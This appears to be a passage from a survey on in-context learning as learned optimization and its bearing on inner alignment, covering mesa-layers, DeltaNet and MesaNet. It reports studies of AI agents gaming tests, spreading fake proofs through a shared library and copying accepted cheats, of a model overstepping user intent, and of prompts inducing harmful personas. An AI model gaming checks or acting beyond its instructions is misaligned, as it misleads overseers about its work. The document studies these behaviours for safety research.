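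The guarantee assumes that training can reach the levels where the two goals conflict, and that the reward is correct there. The main theorem also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. An agent that learns in context can't, because it has to work that out as it acts. If one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, even a perfect learner has to guess on the first pull and loses half a point on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified bound for such cases that allows for this unavoidable regret and is correspondingly weaker.

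### The test on an agent that learns in context

Nobody appears to have tested for goal misgeneralization in an agent that learns a new task from reward in its context. The closest experiment is a bandit study by Laskin and colleagues. In training, rewards lay mostly under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time; in testing, they lay mostly under even-numbered arms equally often. The transformer trained by Algorithm Distillation adapted almost as well as UCB, the method it had copied, but an agent trained with Duan and colleagues' method did not. Training for reward probably taught that agent to favour odd arms, while UCB treats all arms alike. The scores don't show whether the failing agent was competently pursuing a different goal or was just slow to give up a false belief.

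A better design would give the agent a proxy that it has to learn about again in each episode. Suppose that in 98% of training episodes, a lamp lights up whenever a two-armed bandit gives a reward, which happens with probability 0.9 on the better arm and 0.1 on the other. In the remaining 2%, the arm that usually lights the lamp rarely gives a reward. An agent that pursues the lamp loses about 80 of 90 points in such an episode of 100 pulls, but only 1.6 points per episode on average over training. Ordinary training might therefore fail to correct the agent, just as it fails to correct the mouse.

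The test would use new episodes in which the lamp lights without a reward. An agent that explored, worked out which arm lights the lamp and then stayed with it would have learned in context, but learned to light the lamp rather than to get the reward. A false belief that the lamp signals reward would not explain this well. A lit lamp without a reward never occurs in ordinary episodes, so seeing one once is enough for an agent that wants reward to learn that it should ignore the lamp.

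Even then, the agent might not have learned what an unrewarded lamp means, so researchers would also need to look inside the network. They could search for the value that the agent assigns to each arm, check whether it follows the lamp or the reward, and alter it to see whether the choice changes. Many agents have a separate output, the critic, that predicts future reward. It would be a poor substitute for that value because the critic can learn a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, as Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun.

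## Network layers built to minimize a chosen loss in context

Much of the difficulty in the experiments on trained networks was finding an inner objective after training had produced it. Researchers can avoid that search by building the objective into the architecture. Von Oswald and colleagues did this after finding signs of least-squares learning in transformers trained on dynamical systems, and called the result the mesa-layer.

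### The mesa-layer

Like an attention layer, the mesa-layer turns each token into a key k, a value v and a query q. At every token, it uses ridge regression to find the matrix Φ that best maps the keys seen so far to their values:

Φₜ = argmin over Φ of ½ Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − Φkⱼ‖² + (λ/2)‖Φ‖²

The sum runs over tokens 1 to t, and training sets the penalty λ separately for each head. The head then computes Φₜqₜ. The keys are therefore the inputs of a small regression problem, the values are its targets, and the query is the new input. The exact solution is

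Φₜ = GₜRₜ, with Gₜ = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ and Rₜ = (Σⱼ kⱼkⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹

If λ is very large, Rₜ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the layer reduces to linear attention.

Inverting a new matrix at every token would be expensive, but each token only adds kₜkₜᵀ to the matrix. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − (Rₜ₋₁kₜ)(Rₜ₋₁kₜ)ᵀ / (1 + kₜᵀRₜ₋₁kₜ), starting from R₀ = I/λ

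For example, with key-value pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and λ = 1, R goes from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/6, while G is 2 + 8 = 10. Φ is therefore 10/6, or about 1.67, the same result as ridge regression on both pairs at once. For keys of n numbers, updating R this way takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for computing the inverse from scratch.

On the dynamical systems, a single mesa-layer had a lower loss than six layers of linear attention. The best network had only two layers, a softmax layer to pair neighbouring tokens and a mesa-layer to do the regression, and it outperformed a seven-layer transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues count this as support for their account of ordinary transformers, since a layer that does the same job better should improve the network. This is weak support. Least squares is close to the best possible method for these sequences, so a layer that performs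 it would help regardless of what the ordinary layers were doing.

### DeltaNet and test-time training

A cheaper design takes one gradient step per token instead of solving the whole regression. DeltaNet uses only the error on the newest pair, ½‖vₜ − Φkₜ‖², and changes Φ by

Φₜ = Φₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Φₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The network computes the step size βₜ from the current token. This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960.

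For example, suppose the first key is (1, 0), the second is (0.6, 0.8), and both have the value 2. With β = 1, DeltaNet has Φ = (2, 0) after the first pair. This predicts 1.2 for the second key, so the error is 0.8 and Φ becomes (2.48, 0.64). The second prediction is now correct, but the first has risen from 2 to 2.48. The mesa-layer without a penalty finds Φ = (2, 1), which fits both. Linear attention adds the products of values and keys, which gives (3.2, 1.6) and a prediction of 3.2 for each key.

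Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) show in *MesaNet* that many recent designs fit this pattern. In each, Φ acts as the weights of a small model that keeps learning while the larger network runs, an approach called test-time training. The network's own weights stay fixed, and Φ starts afresh with each sequence. The designs differ in the loss and in how thoroughly they minimize it:

| Layer | Loss | Method at each token |
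|---|---|---|
| Linear attention with forgetting | −vᵀΦk for the newest pair, plus a penalty on Φ | One gradient step |
| DeltaNet | Squared error on the newest pair | One gradient step |
| Longhorn | Squared error on the newest pair, plus the distance from the previous Φ | Exact minimum, approximated in practice |
| Atlas | Squared error on a window of recent pairs | One step of a second-order method with momentum |
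| Mesa-layer | Squared error on all pairs so far, plus a penalty on Φ | Exact minimum |

Some members of the family, including Atlas, can also replace the matrix Φ with a small MLP. Linear attention is not really an optimizer, since its step does not depend on the current error. DeltaNet is closer to being one because its update shrinks to zero as the error does.

### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was impractical for language models because it had to process tokens one after another in training. It also worked badly with forgetting, which recurrent language models need. A forget gate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks old information at each token, but in the recursive formula it shrinks the penalty too. With γ = 0.99, the penalty falls more than 20,000-fold over 1,000 tokens, and the calculation becomes unstable. In a language model of about 400 million weights, the original layer was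 already ten times slower to train, and its perplexity was about 23% worse. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

MesaNet instead keeps two running sums and leaves the penalty out of the forgetting:

Gₜ = γₜGₜ₋₁ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜkₜᵀ

It then solves (Hₜ + Λ)x = qₜ for x and outputs Gₜx, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of learned penalties. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts with a guess for x, measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equation, and uses that error to choose the direction and length of the next step. This process can run on many tokens in parallel.

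Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on 15 or 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public collection of text. They gave every competing model the same overall architecture and data, and tuned each one's learning rate separately. The largest MesaNet about matched the transformer's average perplexity on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. It predicted better near the start of a text, and the transformer did better later on. These are the benchmark scores of the 1-billion-weight models after 50 billion tokens, in per cent correct:

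| Task | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer limited to the last 1,024 tokens | Full transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs longer context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning that needs little context | 50.5 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| Recalling facts from the prompt | 41.8 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words, after 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The second row is of little use for comparing the models, because even a transformer that sees only four tokens at a time scores 49.6. The results on learning from examples are mixed. MesaNet was the best at unscrambling words, but in translation the smaller MesaNet scored 3.8, compared with 5.9 for the transformer of the same size. The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

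The gap in recall arises because a transformer stores every past key and value, while a recurrent layer has to fit them into matrices of fixed size. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, so beyond that number the stored pairs start to interfere. Finding the exact minimum of the loss reduces the interference but can't remove it.

Exact minimization also takes more arithmetic, roughly k times as much as linear attention when the layer uses k solver steps. Von Oswald and colleagues used 30 steps in training, but found that an average of about nine was enough afterwards if each head stopped once its error was small. A rough count of multiplications suggests that, for a head with 128-dimensional keys, the layer does less arithmetic than softmax attention only after about 2,000 tokens with 30 steps, or about 800 with nine. Its measured speed was closer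 to that of competing layers than these counts suggest, because moving data in memory takes much of the time when a model generates text.

### Use in released language models

Several large language models now use layers derived from DeltaNet. The most common is Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate. As *SWGDN* (2026) describes it, the layer first shrinks Φ and then corrects the error that the shrunken Φ makes on the newest pair. Kimi Delta Attention does the same but shrinks Φ at a different rate for each coordinate of the key.

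Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, has 80 billion weights and uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every standard attention layer, according to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*. Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, uses the same ratio, with 45 Gated DeltaNet layers out of 60, according to Qwen's model card. Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, announced a model with 2.8 trillion weights in *Kimi K3*. Kimi's model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of a form of standard attention.

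Researchers at Alibaba surveyed such designs in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Of the 11 high-performing open-weight models they compared in September 2026, five used one of these two layers: Kimi K3, three Qwen3.8 models and GLM-5.3-Flash. None used a mesa-layer. All 11 also kept some form of attention that can look up individual past tokens, which fits the recall results for MesaNet. Tan and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't show that any kind of attention makes a model better. The company MiniMax moved from a hybrid with linear attention back to full attention before adopting a sparse form.

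Designers choose these layers for speed and benchmark scores, so they may give up a simple inner loss for an update rule that performs better. In DeltaNet, the same β controls how much of the old prediction the layer erases and how much of the new value v it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate strengths for erasing and writing, and reports an average of 53.1 on language benchmarks, up from 52.1 for Gated DeltaNet. If these strengths were single numbers, b for erasing and a for writing, each step would move the prediction towards (a/b)v instead of v.

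### Whether a known inner loss helps alignment

DeltaNet layers and mesa-layers are attractive for inner alignment research because their design specifies both the quantity they adjust in response to the prompt, Φ, and the loss the adjustments reduce. Nobody knows either of these for an ordinary language model. A researcher could alter Φ partway through a text and watch the layer correct it. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that a single such layer is more interpretable than the chain of layers it replaces, which seems right for small regression networks.

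Hubinger and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2019 that training would be less likely to produce an optimizer of its own if programmers hard-coded the optimization and the network learned only the objective. MesaNet comes close to this arrangement. Its solver produces a series of candidates and measures the error of each, so it is more clearly an optimizer than the trained regression networks were. But the solver isn't a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote it. Von Oswald and colleagues note that training produces the objectives but not the optimizers. The benefit is limited to the kind of optimization the layer supplies. If a task rewards planning, a built-in regression solver does little to remove the incentive to learn to plan.

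The larger problem is that the design fixes only the form of the loss. The keys and values are learned functions of vectors that earlier layers have processed. The formula requires Φk to be close to v, but v could represent the next word, the topic of a document or the user's approval. If training made every value equal to its key, Φ would approach the identity matrix and the loss would be close to zero, though the layer would have learned nothing about the text. Rotating all the values in the original mesa-layer and having the output matrix undo the rotation would also change the layer's targets without changing the network's behavior.

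The objectives also vary within a network. Von Oswald and colleagues found that in almost every layer of MesaNet, the regression problems in one or two heads became harder as the text grew longer, while those in the other heads stayed easy. The heads with harder problems often forgot almost nothing. Qwen3.5 has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers with 64 value heads each, so it runs 2,880 small learning problems at once. To understand what the whole network is doing, researchers would still have to work out what the values represent and how later layers use them, as with an ordinary transformer.

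Even a full account of every head might not reveal what objective the network pursues. Training adjusts the keys and values to improve the model's final output, not to reduce the inner losses for their own sake. Each Φ lasts for only one sequence, so a longer-lasting objective would have to come from the trained weights, and the choice of layer doesn't rule that out.

A model's behavior can't always be predicted from the loss its layers minimize. In the launch announcement for Kimi K3, Kimi warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's intent is unclear. Kimi attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks, and advises users to set explicit limits in the prompt. The fault isn't evidence of a hidden objective, but nobody could have predicted it from the squared error in the model's 69 delta layers.

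## Language models that draw the wrong lesson from their prompts

A prompt can support several lessons equally well, so a model may not learn the one its author meant. Kimi's advice to set limits in the prompt assumes that it will. Suppose a user labels some positive film reviews 1 and some negative restaurant reviews 0. The label could stand for the sentiment or the subject, since the examples fit both. We could find out which rule the model picked up by showing it a positive restaurant review.

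### Examples that fit two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues ran this experiment on many pairs of features. Each prompt contained 16 examples in random order, and both features predicted every label. The features disagreed in all 1,200 test cases, so each answer showed which rule the model had followed. The CoinRun experiment on goal misgeneralization used the same logic, except that its two rules coincided in training instead of in the prompt.

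They tested two versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. On reviews, both generally used sentiment rather than subject, length or punctuation. The models differed on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. When the label could also stand for the genre of the text (government documents or fiction), davinci followed the genre in 88% of cases and text-davinci-002 in only 29%. Both choices fit the examples. The preference comes from training, and a user can't see it in the prompt.

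Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models. In one method, they replaced half the examples with ones that fit the intended rule and contradicted the other rule. When they steered text-davinci-002 away from the standard task, the share of answers that followed the intended rule rose from 30.5% to only 51.6%, averaged over features and datasets. When the intended rule was whether the second sentence contained a negation, the share barely rose, from 34.7% to 35.4%.

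That is a surprisingly weak response. For a learner that assumes each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, eight contradictions favour the intended negation rule by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. So the model either initially gave that rule an extremely low probability or made poor use of the evidence. A regression method that fitted both features to the 16 examples would have dropped the standard rule, unless it stopped after very few steps. Adding a sentence after each example to explain its label worked better, raising the average to 64.3%.

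### Harmless facts about a harmful person

A prompt can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the prompt never mentions. Researchers first saw such broad changes after fine-tuning. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported emergent misalignment from narrow examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. Such examples themselves show bad conduct, so the model has a precedent in the prompt for behaving badly on other subjects.

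Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested prompts that contained no bad conduct in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They filled the prompt with questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. Each fact was harmless, and none named him. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B five questions about its identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They varied the number of facts, collected 100 answers of each kind for each number, and had another model score them.

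Llama identified itself as Hitler in half its answers after about six facts in the prompt. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. Berczi and colleagues also give a figure of 20 to 30 for prompts with 32 facts, so the size of the drop is unclear. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

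In another experiment, they put the Hitler facts in tags and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama then answered as Hitler when the question had tags, and stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

Other results suggest that the model was inferring who was speaking. Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models and found that half the answers matched the persona after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment, while harmful ones expressed their characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. Berczi and colleagues found essentially no shift from lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 facts. They suggest that such lists don't point to any character the model has learned well.

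The speed of the change also fits a simple model of inference. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that the log-odds of a persona after N examples are

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the starting value, and m is the strength of a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal vectors. If b = −6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the persona reaches even odds after nine examples, or after four if steering adds 2 to the log-odds. The researchers fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on five personas, including a psychopathic one. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that examples and steering act on the same quantity. It is weaker evidence about how the network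 computes that quantity, because a network that adjusted the log-odds by small gradient steps could produce a similar curve.

It is also unclear how far the model's values change. A reader who tried 15 of the Hitler facts on Llama got replies saying that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues had seen the same thing, and agreed that in-context persona induction "is largely role-play". On this reading, the model infers that the user wants it to play a character. That inference may be wrong and the answers harmful, but the model's values needn't have changed.

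*Personascope*, a June 2026 follow-up by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, compared several ways of giving a model a persona. When the persona came from examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as the Harry Potter villain Lord Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. It answered when the persona came from fine-tuning or a two-sentence system prompt. A model's claim to be someone is therefore poor evidence of what it will do. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given in-context examples.

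### Cheating that spreads through shared work

AI agents that work in teams also read one another's output and can learn things from it that nobody intended. In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to the news site tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints.

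Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking spreads in 17 controlled experiments, most of them with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

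Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, where each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents could have learned two things from the record: how to pass the test, and that cheating was tolerated. Vaid separated these by changing what the record contained and by removing a sentence that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Results from three of the experiments, put side by side, give these rates of cheating:

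| What the agent saw | With the acceptance sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier work | 44% | 6% |
| A teammate's cheat, without labels | 88% | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% | 81% |

The cells come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But an example of a cheat raised the cheating rate to 64% even when nothing indicated that anyone had accepted it. Permission also mattered, since 30 of 68 agents cheated when given the acceptance sentence but no example to copy. Vaid emphasizes permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but the example seems to have had at least as large an effect.

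Rejecting a cheat withdrew permission for it, but agents could still see the example, and many copied it. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

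The effect depended on the model. When shown one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also tested whether the lesson carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared without the original context. The weights never changed, so the experiment provides no evidence of a new long-term goal.

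### Persona inference or an inner optimizer

In all these experiments, the model drew a different lesson from its context than the prompt's author intended. This resembles a proxy objective, but a simpler explanation is that the model infers what task it faces or what character it should play and continues the text accordingly.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the prompt is further evidence about which character is speaking, then facts about Hitler should change the model's answers about ethics, while facts about a kind scientist should not. This account doesn't require the network to search for outputs that score well on an objective.

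Vaid's results fit this explanation less well. If agents were inferring their own character, a cheat in their own past should be stronger evidence than a teammate's. But all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat shown as a teammate's work, and only 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The persona account also doesn't easily explain why the acceptance sentence led agents to cheat, since it didn't show them a character. A third of agents used a method that a reviewer had just rejected, which they should have avoided if training had given the model a proxy objective of getting its code past whatever check is in place. They may simply have copied the only code they had seen pass the test.

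Persona inference doesn't rule out an inner optimizer either. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to keep users engaged and learns to switch to whichever persona seems most engaging. The network as a whole would then be searching for a persona that keeps users engaged, even if none of the personas had that goal. It could meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer while everything it wrote sounded like some ordinary character.

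Marks and colleagues also report a hint of preferences outside the Assistant's own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water, and asked it to continue the user's text. The coin landed on the side for the puzzle in 88% of the continuations and on the side for the poisoning plan in 1%. The model's base version showed no clear preference across many such messages. Sonnet 4.5's preference could come from a goal in the network itself or from the Assistant's traits carrying over into other voices, and Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter.

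To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to intervene on the persona inside the network. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled misalignment in fine-tuned models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. Personas created by a prompt showed no such pattern. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the persona. Evidence from fine-tuned models, including the role of the toxic persona feature, therefore may not carry over to prompted ones.

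The closest measurement on a prompted model comes from a probe that Vaid trained on Llama-3.1-8B to detect permission to cheat. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, the model's internal vectors scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, and Vaid did not test whether altering the vectors changed the model's behaviour.

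A more decisive test would change what cheating achieves while keeping the examples the same. Researchers could show agents the same cheating teammates, but tell them that hidden, correct tests now decide which code is accepted. An agent that only continued the pattern would still write code to pass the faulty test. One that optimized for acceptance would write honest code, and might look for a new trick if the hidden tests also had a flaw. A model playing a character who cared about acceptance would behave the same way, so the researchers would then have to repeat the comparison with the persona's internal features held fixed. If the agent stopped responding to the change in tests, its goal probably belonged to the character. If it still adapted, the researchers could look for an internal score that ranks possible submissions by their chance of acceptance, and alter that score to see whether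 the agent's choice of code changes too.

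## Why papers on in-context learning say little about inner alignment

The experiments on personas and cheating raise the question of what objective a model pursues. Papers that explain in-context learning as optimization seldom address it, even when they use terms from alignment research. Hubinger and colleagues raised two safety concerns about learned optimizers, that they might appear where nobody intended them and that they might optimize for the wrong thing. Zheng and colleagues also asked two questions about mesa-optimizers in transformers. The first, when they emerge, is close to Hubinger and colleagues' first concern. The second is about a mesa-optimizer's "capability limitation", meaning how well it predicts rather than what it optimizes for.

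### Five papers compared

Five papers from 2022 to 2026 explain in-context learning as a fitting procedure or compare it with one. Their abstracts and introductions differ in how much they take from alignment research:

| Paper | Cites Hubinger and colleagues | Uses "mesa-optimization" or "mesa-optimizer" | Discusses misaligned objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues on regression (2022) | Yes | Yes | No |
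| von Oswald and colleagues on dynamical systems (2023) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Akata and colleagues (2026) | No | No | No |
| Letey and colleagues (2026) | No | No | No |
| Chlon and Huang (2026) | No | No | No |

These five papers are not a random sample, since they all bear on the gradient-descent account and the first two come from the same group. Five papers are also too few to establish a trend, and Zheng and colleagues did put "mesa-optimization" in their title in 2024. But all three of the 2026 papers cite the 2022 regression paper, so its result has spread without the term. Someone could follow this research for years without learning that it bears on a question in AI safety.

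One sentence in the sample mentions danger. In the discussion section of the first version of their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that they "do not wish to comment here on the possible risks" of mesa-optimization, and they offered their system to the AI safety community as a simple toy model. In the 2024 revision, they call the system a "concrete toy model" and no longer mention risks.

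The gap in these papers is mostly about inner alignment, the second of Hubinger and colleagues' concerns. The first was that an optimizer can appear without anyone intending it, and von Oswald and colleagues addressed this clearly when they called it a "surprising revelation" that training had discovered a solver for an optimization problem.

### Objectives that seem to agree

The most direct explanation is that these experiments don't involve two different objectives that could be misaligned. In the hypothesis that von Oswald and colleagues tested on dynamical systems, the mesa-objective "coincides with the base-objective", except that it applies to a different model. If a network is trained to predict and predicts by reducing prediction error, there seems to be little to say about its goals.

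However, when the same researchers gave their networks regression prompts, the networks' objective differed from the user's, and the networks fitted spurious pairs along with the correct ones. The researchers concluded that the networks' performance was "not far from optimal". It was close to optimal for the loss that the networks had constructed, but not for the user. The researchers did not describe this as a network succeeding at its own objective while failing at the user's.

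Another of their experiments could have raised the same question. They gave a network examples of one regression task, with matrix W₁, followed by examples of a second, with matrix W₂. The error on the second task fell as its examples accumulated, and they described this as the network overwriting the first task. Least squares on all the examples would do something different. Leaving the spurious pairs aside, after n₁ examples of the first task and n₂ of the second, its estimate is roughly

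Φ ≈ (n₁W₁ + n₂W₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

With 20 examples of each task, the estimate is the average of the two matrices, W₁ and W₂. With 20 of the first and 80 of the second, it is still one fifth W₁. The error falls steadily, but a user who has moved on to the second task wants W₂ alone. Falling error doesn't show whether the network has dropped its old objective or is only diluting it. Researchers could tell by measuring how much of W₁ remains in its answers.

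### Tasks with a known best answer

Researchers choose these tasks because they can solve them. Von Oswald and colleagues say they "focus on solvable tasks", and they left out noise so there would be an exact answer. Letey and colleagues value regression because it is simple enough for explicit analysis but still reveals differences between architectures. On such a task, researchers can measure exactly how far a network falls short, and it's natural to see any shortfall as inaccuracy.

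Yet a known answer also makes a rival objective easier to detect. Researchers recognized goal misgeneralization in CoinRun because they knew where the coin was. Letey and colleagues studied a setting where a similar test would be possible. In their prompts, nearby inputs resemble one another, and the correlation between inputs k places apart is e^(−k/ξ). They found that networks predict better when the query also resembles the inputs just before it, and that softmax attention gains much more from this than linear attention.

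Suppose ξ = 10, so the query has a correlation of about 0.90 with the last input. A network could take the last answer, multiply it by 0.90 and never estimate the hidden weights w at all. Ignoring noise, and on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, this shortcut has an error of

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18

By comparison, the best single layer of linear attention has an error of about 0.2 with 128 independent examples in 32 dimensions, the sizes that Letey and colleagues used. But if the query is unrelated to the earlier inputs, the shortcut's error rises to 1 + e^(−0.2), or about 1.82, which is worse than answering zero.

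Letey and colleagues attribute the improvement to a useful signal that softmax attention is better at exploiting. They may be right, since a good predictor should use both the resemblance and an estimate of w. But when a network is trained only on related queries, its training data barely distinguish between two rules it could learn. Testing it on unrelated queries would show how far it had learned each one.

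### Failure as distribution shift

Researchers in this literature usually attribute a network's failures to distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the training data. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, say their one-layer regression network did badly on inputs from a wider range because its step size suited the training range.

This explanation is complete for that network, and attributing a wrong goal to it would add nothing. But the term "distribution shift" identifies only where errors occur, not what the network still does competently there. It applies both to a network whose predictions are too large because of its step size and to one that accurately fits the wrong pairs. Distinguishing the two requires a control like the one with spurious pairs.

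### A word with two meanings

The dispute over what counts as a mesa-optimizer may also discourage discussion of its goals. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) keeps the original requirement of an internal search guided by an explicit objective. Zheng and colleagues require only that the forward pass be equivalent to optimizing some inner objective. They can therefore describe a layer that takes one gradient step as "verifying the mesa-optimization hypothesis", even though the layer compares no candidates.

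Under the looser definition, an objective is a formula whose minimization would produce the network's answers, and researchers have little reason to ask whether such a formula is aligned with anyone's intentions. Under the stricter definition, the objective is part of the mechanism that chooses the output, so its content matters for alignment.

The dispute over the definition of "mesa-optimization" doesn't do much to explain why these papers say little about inner alignment. It evidently didn't deter the researchers who use the word, and the sharpest objections to their usage came from forum writers interested in alignment. Researchers can also study misaligned objectives without settling the definition, as they did in the experiments on goal misgeneralization, which didn't rely on an inner optimizer.

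### Incentives and the divide between communities

Researchers also have professional reasons to prefer theory and better architectures. Von Oswald and colleagues end the regression paper by suggesting layers that fully solve a regression problem, studies of larger models, and changes to transformers or their training that would improve in-context learning. The first suggestion led to the mesa-layer. Letey and colleagues acknowledge university fellowships, American government grants, a Simons Foundation collaboration on the physics of learning, and a gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, but no organization devoted to AI safety.

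One list of funders is weak evidence about a whole field, and it doesn't show what motivated the researchers. Incentives also explain the lack of experiments better than the lack of discussion. An experiment on conflicting objectives could take months that a group would rather spend developing a faster layer, but a paragraph about what the results mean for inner alignment would take almost no time.

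The separation between the two communities is another possible cause. It might explain why the papers leave out objections about retargetability, but not why a paper that cites *Risks from Learned Optimization* leaves out the risks. Hubinger and colleagues circulated *Risks* as a preprint, and researchers on in-context learning often cite preprints, including this one. Much of the argument that followed took place on forums such as LessWrong, where machine learning researchers may never see it, although von Oswald took part in one of those discussions.

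### Whether the silence is justified

A regression network's inner loss doesn't persist beyond its prompt, so an experiment on one can't show anything about deceptive alignment. Perhaps the researchers were right not to speculate about it.

That defence works for deception and power-seeking, but less well for the simpler question of whether two objectives conflict. The spurious pairs make it possible to measure this in a network with no long-term aims. Von Oswald and colleagues also did not express the view attributed to them in this defence. They declined to comment on the risks and never called the concerns about them confused.

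The apparent agreement between the training objective and the learned optimizer's objective seems the best explanation, because researchers include it in their own statement of the hypothesis. When the two objectives diverge, researchers can then describe the result as distribution shift. Incentives probably account for some of the missing experiments. The lack of peer review looks like the weakest explanation, because people read the central paper anyway.

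### An agenda that includes the question

The most substantial exception is a research agenda, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). It lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, with each question meant to be about the size of a dissertation. The first challenge is that nobody understands how in-context learning works, and one of its subsections discusses whether mesa-optimization is responsible.

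The agenda by Anwar and colleagues compares two theories of in-context learning. In the first, a model learns patterns in training and matches the prompt to one of them. Anwar and colleagues object that current versions of this theory explain only learning from examples, whereas models can also learn from interactive feedback and learn several tasks in sequence. In the second, the model has learned an optimization algorithm and an objective. They see "overwhelming evidence" that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks this way, but consider it unclear whether training on language produces the same mechanism. "Overwhelming" is too strong for the deeper networks, because the agenda itself describes their algorithm as disputed.

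Eight research questions close the discussion of in-context learning:

- Can either theory explain the full range of what language models do in context?
- How does in-context learning differ from established kinds of learning?
- Which learning algorithms can transformers implement?
- Which simplified settings resemble language but remain tractable?
- How wide a range of functions can different architectures approximate in context?
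- What can interpretability contribute to a general understanding?
- Which properties of large text datasets produce in-context learning?
- How do the stages of training affect it, and could developers use this to strengthen or weaken it?

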